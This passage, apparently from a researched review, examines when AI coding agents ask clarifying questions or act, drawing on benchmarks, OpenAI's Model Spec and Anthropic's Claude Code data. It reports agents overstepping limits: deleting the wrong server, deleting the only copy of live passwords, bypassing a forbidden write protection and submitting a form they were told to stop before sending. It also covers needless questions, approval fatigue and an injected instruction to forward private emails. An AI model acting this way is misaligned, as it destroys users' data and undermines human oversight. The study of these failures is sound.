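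The researchers worded each task in 32 ways, which gave 2,208 requests. They varied how clearly a request stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether the job was on a contained system or a shared or production one. The environment and the one correct action stayed the same throughout. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode ran without requiring approval for individual commands.

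An agent acts on the wrong target if it changes an object other than the intended one, for example by deleting the billing team's server instead of the website's. It exceeds its scope if it does something broader or more destructive than the task needs, even to the right object, for example by deleting the website's server along with unrelated data on it.

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The abstract's figure is higher, at 55.8% to 67.8%, because it covers only runs in which the agent acted and leaves out the many in which it asked a question or stopped without acting.

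| Share of all runs | Correct action only | Wrong target | Too much, but no wrong target | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 12.1% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 11.9% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 13.9% | 44.5% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 31.8% |

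The "too much" column is the rate of crossing either boundary minus the wrong-target rate. The paper reports higher rates for exceeding scope because most runs with a wrong target also count as exceeding scope.

Naming the target exactly does much more to prevent agents from acting on the wrong object than to prevent them from doing too much. When requests identified the object exactly, 9.6% of the runs in which agents acted had a wrong target, compared with 75.1% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The share of these runs in which agents did too much without touching a wrong object was 22.5% with an exact target and 16.3% with the vaguest references. An engineer who types the server's full name has therefore mostly removed the risk of losing the wrong server, but she still needs to know what the agent plans to do.

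Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could do more damage, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. Under the ask-or-act rule, they should have been more cautious on the shared or production systems. Claude Code did ask slightly more often there, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%. The only sign of risk was where the job took place, so an explicit warning that the action was irreversible might have had more effect.

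Agents asked more when the target was unclear, probably because "which server?" is an easy question to form. Codex-5.1-mini also asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, and the researchers suspect this is because Codex makes asking easier by providing a tool for it. They counted the questions but did not measure whether an answer would have led to the right action. The models were small or are now dated, so the rates may be too high for the best current agents.

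### Stating the limits in advance

Stating the limits before an agent starts can also prevent overstepping. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested this with harmless requests that an agent could complete without doing anything extra. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some live passwords. In the paper's illustration, three of the four agents deleted the passwords.

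The main comparison used 76 pairs of tasks in Claude Code. In each pair, one prompt had a "Scope of consent" block that stated what the user had authorised, and the other did not. The rest of the prompt, the files and the automatic scoring rules were identical.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overstepped with the block | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
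| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0% to 17.1% (13 of 76 tasks) comes from Claude Code running another company's model. Because so much stayed the same within each pair, the block is a convincing explanation for the difference in these tasks. But the researchers chose the tasks by hand and describe the result as an upper bound.

The effect nearly disappeared in their larger benchmark of 500 tasks, which also varied the style of the prompt, the number of files and other features. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of tasks with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones, a gap that chance could explain. The original result was also unstable for MiniMax, whose rate of overstepping without the block fell from 21.1% to 6.6% in a repeat. Stating the limits seems to help a lot in some tasks, but the average benefit could be small, and an agent may still cross a stated limit.

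The whole benchmark covered four products and six models in about 7,500 runs. The product made a larger difference than the consent block. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent, although OpenHands completed about as many tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands asking before it continues. However, they had switched off its confirmation setting for the test, so some other feature may be responsible. The scoring also exaggerates the rates a little. When people reviewed 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the program had marked as overstepping.

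Overstepping is probably milder in ordinary work. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a language model playing the user and three newer models as the agent. Overstepping scores averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10, and about seven in ten continuations scored 1.

The models' behavior varied by situation, which the average does not show. When the simulated user asked only questions, such as "why is this slow?", Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next model to treat them as instructions to change something. It also kept bypassing the write protection on a file after the project's instructions forbade it, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely. How well a written limit works may therefore depend on the model.

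### When people approve everything

When people have to approve every action, they stop reading the requests, which weakens approval as a safeguard. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are safe and a careful person would approve them too. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

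Anthropic published these results to support a change that reduces the number of prompts. The testers were also in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving faster from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while a command to delete srv-0417 looks just like the one the engineer wanted, so she would probably be even less likely than the testers to stop it.

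Under the ask-or-act rule, an approval prompt is worth r(1 − p)(G − B), where r is now the chance that the person notices a mistake. In the earlier example of permanent deletion, (1 − p)(G − B) was 9. The table shows this value multiplied by the refusal rates from the experiment.

| When the prompt appears | Chance of noticing (r) | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 0.17 | 1.53 |
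| After 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent has a 30% chance of being wrong and a click carries a penalty of 0.5 (less than the 2 assumed for answering a full question), the prompt is worth showing early in the session but not later. For a routine command with a 1% chance of error, even the early prompt would be worth only about 0.05. Each needless prompt may also make people less likely to notice the one that matters.

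People do seem to read some approval requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Attention may not explain the whole gap, since users may also reject a plan because they want a different design. But a plan describes the agent's interpretation of the task, which users can often judge more easily than a command.

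Reading a confirmation question carefully doesn't help if the person doesn't know the relevant fact. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, found that 56 of 100 real coding sessions began with instructions that omitted something the project turned out to need. In their main example, payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries each payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. If the agent asks, "Shall I add the retry module?", an owner who doesn't know this will say yes even after reading the question carefully.

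Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user's instruction leaves out requirements that the agent could discover from the project. Eight leading models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower on these tasks than when the instruction included every requirement. Putting the agents in a plan mode did not close the gap. The user can learn of a missing requirement from a plan only if the agent has already found it.

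### What the question has to contain

A useful confirmation for the engineer would combine the agent's reading with what it found and what it is about to do:

"There are two test servers. I think you mean the website one you set up on Monday, not the billing team's. Deleting it will permanently erase its disk, and I found no backup. I won't change anything else. Shall I delete it?"

The agent identifies the server by something she will recognise, and mentions the other one so she can see there was a choice. It tells her what she would lose, which she may not have known. It also limits the action to that server. If the agent wants to delete anything else, it should ask separately, so that a "yes" to the server doesn't become permission for the rest. The exact command can go underneath for anyone who wants to check it.

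This wording suits an agent that has good reason to favour one server. If both are equally likely, the agent should ask, "The website's test server or the billing team's?" Someone who approves prompts by habit can say yes to a wrong guess, but they have to name a server to answer this question.

An agent also has to get confirmation while the action can still be stopped. A Romanian news article, Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fill in a form and stop before sending it. The model sent the form, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. An agent should not rely on a later check unless it knows there will be one.

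Finally, the command has to match what the person approved. If the engineer agrees to delete the website's server and the agent then finds that another team has stored files on it, her approval no longer covers the deletion, and the agent should ask again.

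## What deployed assistants are told to do, and what they do

An engineer can tell her agent to check with her before it deletes a server, but most people never give such an instruction, so the agent behaves as its developer trained it to. OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in its public Model Spec, which it has revised several times. Anthropic has published figures on how its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask.

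### From asking to guessing aloud

The first draft of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) has a short rule headed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". Under this rule, the assistant should ask instead of guessing when a request in a live conversation is "markedly unclear". OpenAI intended the draft partly for people who label training data. A written rule could give them a reason to choose a clarifying question over the direct answer that raters tend to prefer.

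In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) changed the heading to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The assistant can now ask a clarifying question, state or confirm its assumptions, answer based on the most likely interpretation, explain what information would improve its answer, or combine these.

The default also changed, so the assistant should now usually attempt the task and mention what other information would help. It should not do so if the request is completely unclear or too hard to attempt with the information available, or if a wrong assumption would do too much harm. OpenAI's examples of harm are making a financial transaction and sending an ex a text meant for a spouse. A trivial question may waste the user's time, and the assistant may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. This guidance follows the ask-or-act rule but gives no numbers.

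OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of October that year, keeps this default and adds guidance that suits agents:

- The assistant should try to fill gaps from the conversation, files or the web, and ask only if it is still uncertain.
- It can ask at once, or after it has gathered information and sketched some plans.
- It should announce steps that the request logically requires, but need not wait for approval. It should get confirmation for anything the request doesn't clearly imply.
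- Where it can, it should start on preliminary work while it waits for an answer.

The third point would not protect the engineer's server. "Delete the test server" logically requires a deletion, so an agent that had picked the wrong server could announce what it was doing and carry on. Stopping the agent depends on OpenAI's separate rules about irreversible actions.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. Neither entry mentions clarifying questions, though both updates include small edits. The August update clarifies how an assistant should handle false premises. A manager's mistaken belief that newer backups exist is one such premise.

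### Where the examples draw the line

OpenAI illustrates the rule with sample requests and acceptable replies.

| Request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for the user's husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction |
| The roster of "the Giants" | Ask which of three teams, or answer for San Francisco if it remembers that the user is a fan |
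| Translate Python code into JavaScript and output only the code | Assume one environment and say so in a comment in the code |
| What a pill is for, with a blurry photo of the bottle | Ask for the name of the medication |

"Rochester" and "the Giants" each have several well-known referents, but OpenAI treats them differently. It gives no probabilities, but a first guess that is more likely to be right for Rochester would explain the difference. Suppose a wrong answer is 4 points worse than a right one and asking a question carries a penalty of 1 point. If four in five people who say "Rochester" mean the one in New York, guessing loses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average, so the assistant should guess. If only half of those who say "the Giants" mean the San Francisco team, guessing loses 0.5 × 4 = 2 points on average, so the assistant should ask.

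The card example is harder to reconcile with the default. OpenAI marks a generic card as a violation because it "would not really advance the conversation", but the request has only one meaning and a poor draft does no harm, so an attempt seems more consistent with the rule. OpenAI's reason may hold for someone with a particular memory in mind, but someone who has no idea what to write might learn more from a sample card than from a question about tone. The assistant could also write a short draft and ask its questions underneath, which the rule allows.

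### Agreeing on limits before the work starts

OpenAI added two sections on agents in September 2025. The first requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of what the assistant may do on its own, called a scope of autonomy. The scope covers the sub-goals the assistant may pursue, the side effects the user will accept, and when the assistant must pause.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a list that includes non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings. The user hadn't mentioned any of these and can correct them all in one reply. The assistant then books the trip without asking about each ticket. OpenAI warns that if the scope is too narrow, people start to confirm everything automatically. Anthropic later reported this approval fatigue.

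In the second section, on side effects, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. An agent that took the same approach to the office manager's backups would move them somewhere safe, and it wouldn't need to know right away what she meant by "old".

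The sections on scope and side effects also have more authority than the rule on clarifying questions. That rule is a guideline, so a user can override it just by seeming impatient. Neither users nor developers can override these sections, which are at the highest level. A user can agree to a wider scope, but the assistant still has to limit irreversible effects within it.

OpenAI treats confirming with the user as the safer choice in three further situations: when an instruction seems to conflict with what the user wants, when the user may have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", and when it is unclear who wrote the instruction. For example, a user might paste in an article without noticing that it ends with an instruction to forward private emails. An agent that checked only for ambiguous wording would miss all three situations, since none of them depends on it.

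### When nobody is there to answer

Developers often send a model's output straight to another program. If that program expects JavaScript and receives "What runtime environment will the code be executed in?", it will probably fail. OpenAI's 2024 draft of its Model Spec therefore included a developer setting under which the assistant would, by default, not ask clarifying questions. Under the 2025 version, the assistant should assume it is talking to a person unless the developer requires a fixed data format or asks for something like "just the code". With either of those instructions, it should go ahead even if the request is somewhat ambiguous.

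In a pair of examples, a developer asks an assistant only to add type annotations to a function that should find the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search at zero, so it returns zero for any list of positive numbers. In a chat, the assistant should add the annotations and point out the likely bug. If the developer has asked for the modified code and nothing else, the assistant should add the annotations without fixing or mentioning the bug. The developer then gets output their program can use, but no warning about the bug.

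OpenAI is less strict about the JavaScript translation and lets the assistant record its assumption in a code comment. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, and anyone who reads the code later can see it. An unattended agent could leave a similar note in its log, but only for choices that somebody can still reverse.

Developers can also give the assistant a tool for asking questions in a format their program can display. Having this tool may affect behaviour as much as the written rule does. In the tests on deleting and rolling back, one model asked about three times as often in a product that provided such a tool.

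### How far models follow the rules

A published rule is not evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually for behaviour up to three months ahead. It says that models fall short because training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach the wrong habit, and can't include every situation. A model may also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

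OpenAI released a set of tests with that post and reports that newer models comply with the Spec better overall. The tests are designed to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. A model could pass a few examples like the Rochester one and still guess without saying so in an unfamiliar case.

Models seldom ask clarifying questions in independent tests, but they may still be following OpenAI's current rule, which allows them to answer and state their assumption, as in "I have assumed you mean the 2016 film". The rule doesn't favour choosing the film without mentioning the choice. The tests of ambiguous text questions counted both kinds of reply as direct answers, so they can't show how often models followed the rule.

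Anthropic puts more emphasis on asking than OpenAI, whose guideline gives more weight to the user's time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks and encourages other developers to do the same. It treats this as a safety measure, because an agent that stops when it is unsure hands the decision back to a person who may not be watching every step. The two companies may differ less in practice than in emphasis, since Anthropic is writing about agents and OpenAI also wants agents to be cautious when a mistake would be hard to undo.

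### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's study covers real use from late 2025 to early 2026. To compare how often Claude asked questions with how often users interrupted it, the company sorted 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more as goals became more complex, but the rate of questions rose faster, and on complex goals Claude paused to ask more often than users interrupted it.

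Anthropic also grouped the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop.

| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
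| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

The 13% figure is too low for clarifying questions in the broad sense used so far, because when Claude offers a choice between approaches, it often learns a preference the user didn't state, such as whether to fix a slow page by rewriting the query or by storing its results. Together the two categories make up 48%. Some of those choices may have been needless, since the user may not have cared which approach Claude took. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which Claude proposes an approach before changing anything, and Anthropic says such features may have affected the results.

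Claude classified the sessions. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented staff from reading the users' sessions. Judging why Claude stopped, or how complex the goal was, leaves more room for error than detecting that a turn ended in a question, which is fairly easy. A model that misses an ambiguity while it works might miss it again when it classifies the session.

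Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some ability to judge its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The rate of questions alone doesn't show whether Claude asks them when they are needed.

| | Careful agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 15 | 15 |
| Questions that were needed | 15 | 3 |
| Unnecessary questions | 0 | 12 |
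| Needed questions never asked | 5 | 17 |

Both agents would have the same question rate in Anthropic's data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare what each user wanted with what the agent did. The benchmarks allow this comparison because the researchers already have the full instructions for each task, but in real sessions often only the user knows what they wanted.

Interruptions give limited evidence of questions Claude failed to ask. The most common reason users interrupted Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. A user who stops Claude to explain that the company uses a different database may be answering a question Claude should have asked. But the category also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes, and it leaves out users who discovered the problem only after Claude had finished.

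More experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions' experience. They were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step, which happened in roughly 20% of sessions among newer users and over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users shift from approving actions to monitoring the work and stepping in. If so, Claude's own questions would matter more when such a user isn't watching.

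### Draft first or ask first

Developers still have to choose what an assistant does when a request is incomplete but not dangerous. One argument for writing a quick draft is that people often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. Someone who can't say whether a card should be funny or romantic can still tell that a joke is wrong for it. In Anthropic's data, 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements during the task, and asking questions at the start could not have fully prevented these.

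Supporters of asking first argue that a draft may take a long time to produce and longer to repair, particularly if later work depends on it. They also argue that a question makes people think about what they need. A manager who has to say which files count as "old" may realise that the lawyers still need some of them.

Both sides can use the ask-or-act rule but disagree about its inputs. Suppose a first draft has a 30% chance of being right, the penalty for repairing a wrong draft is 4, and the penalty for asking a question is 1. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking avoids an average repair penalty of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. That is more than 1, so the assistant should ask. If the user can give a useful answer only one time in four, the average saving drops to 0.7, and the assistant should write the draft. A draft therefore suits people who can't yet describe what they want, provided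 it is quick to fix.

In Anthropic's data, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a wrong attempt usually wastes little time. In a separate sample of actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the longest Claude Code turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent that guesses wrong at the start of such a turn could spend most of an hour on the wrong task.

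A visible plan is a compromise between the two. OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. The user doesn't have to reply if the plan looks right. As with implicit confirmations in telephone systems, this works only if the user reads the plan in time.

Neither company has published much evidence about which default users prefer. Anthropic's study doesn't report how satisfied users were after Claude asked a question, or how many gave up when it did. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests people had to step in less as the agent improved, but it doesn't separate the effect of better questions from that of better programming. OpenAI advertises GPT-5.4 as needing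 "less back and forth", which suggests it thinks customers want fewer exchanges, but it gives no measurements of this.

The two experiments with people, one on CollabLLM and one on everyday decisions, fill only part of the gap. Both found higher satisfaction, but CollabLLM's users couldn't leave early, so that study couldn't measure abandonment. People checked results less after an assistant had asked them questions, which is some evidence against the claim that questions make people think, although they might still have thought harder about the request.

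Data on abandonment would also need careful interpretation, because someone who closes the window after a clarifying question may be annoyed, or may have realised that they need to ask the lawyers which files to keep.
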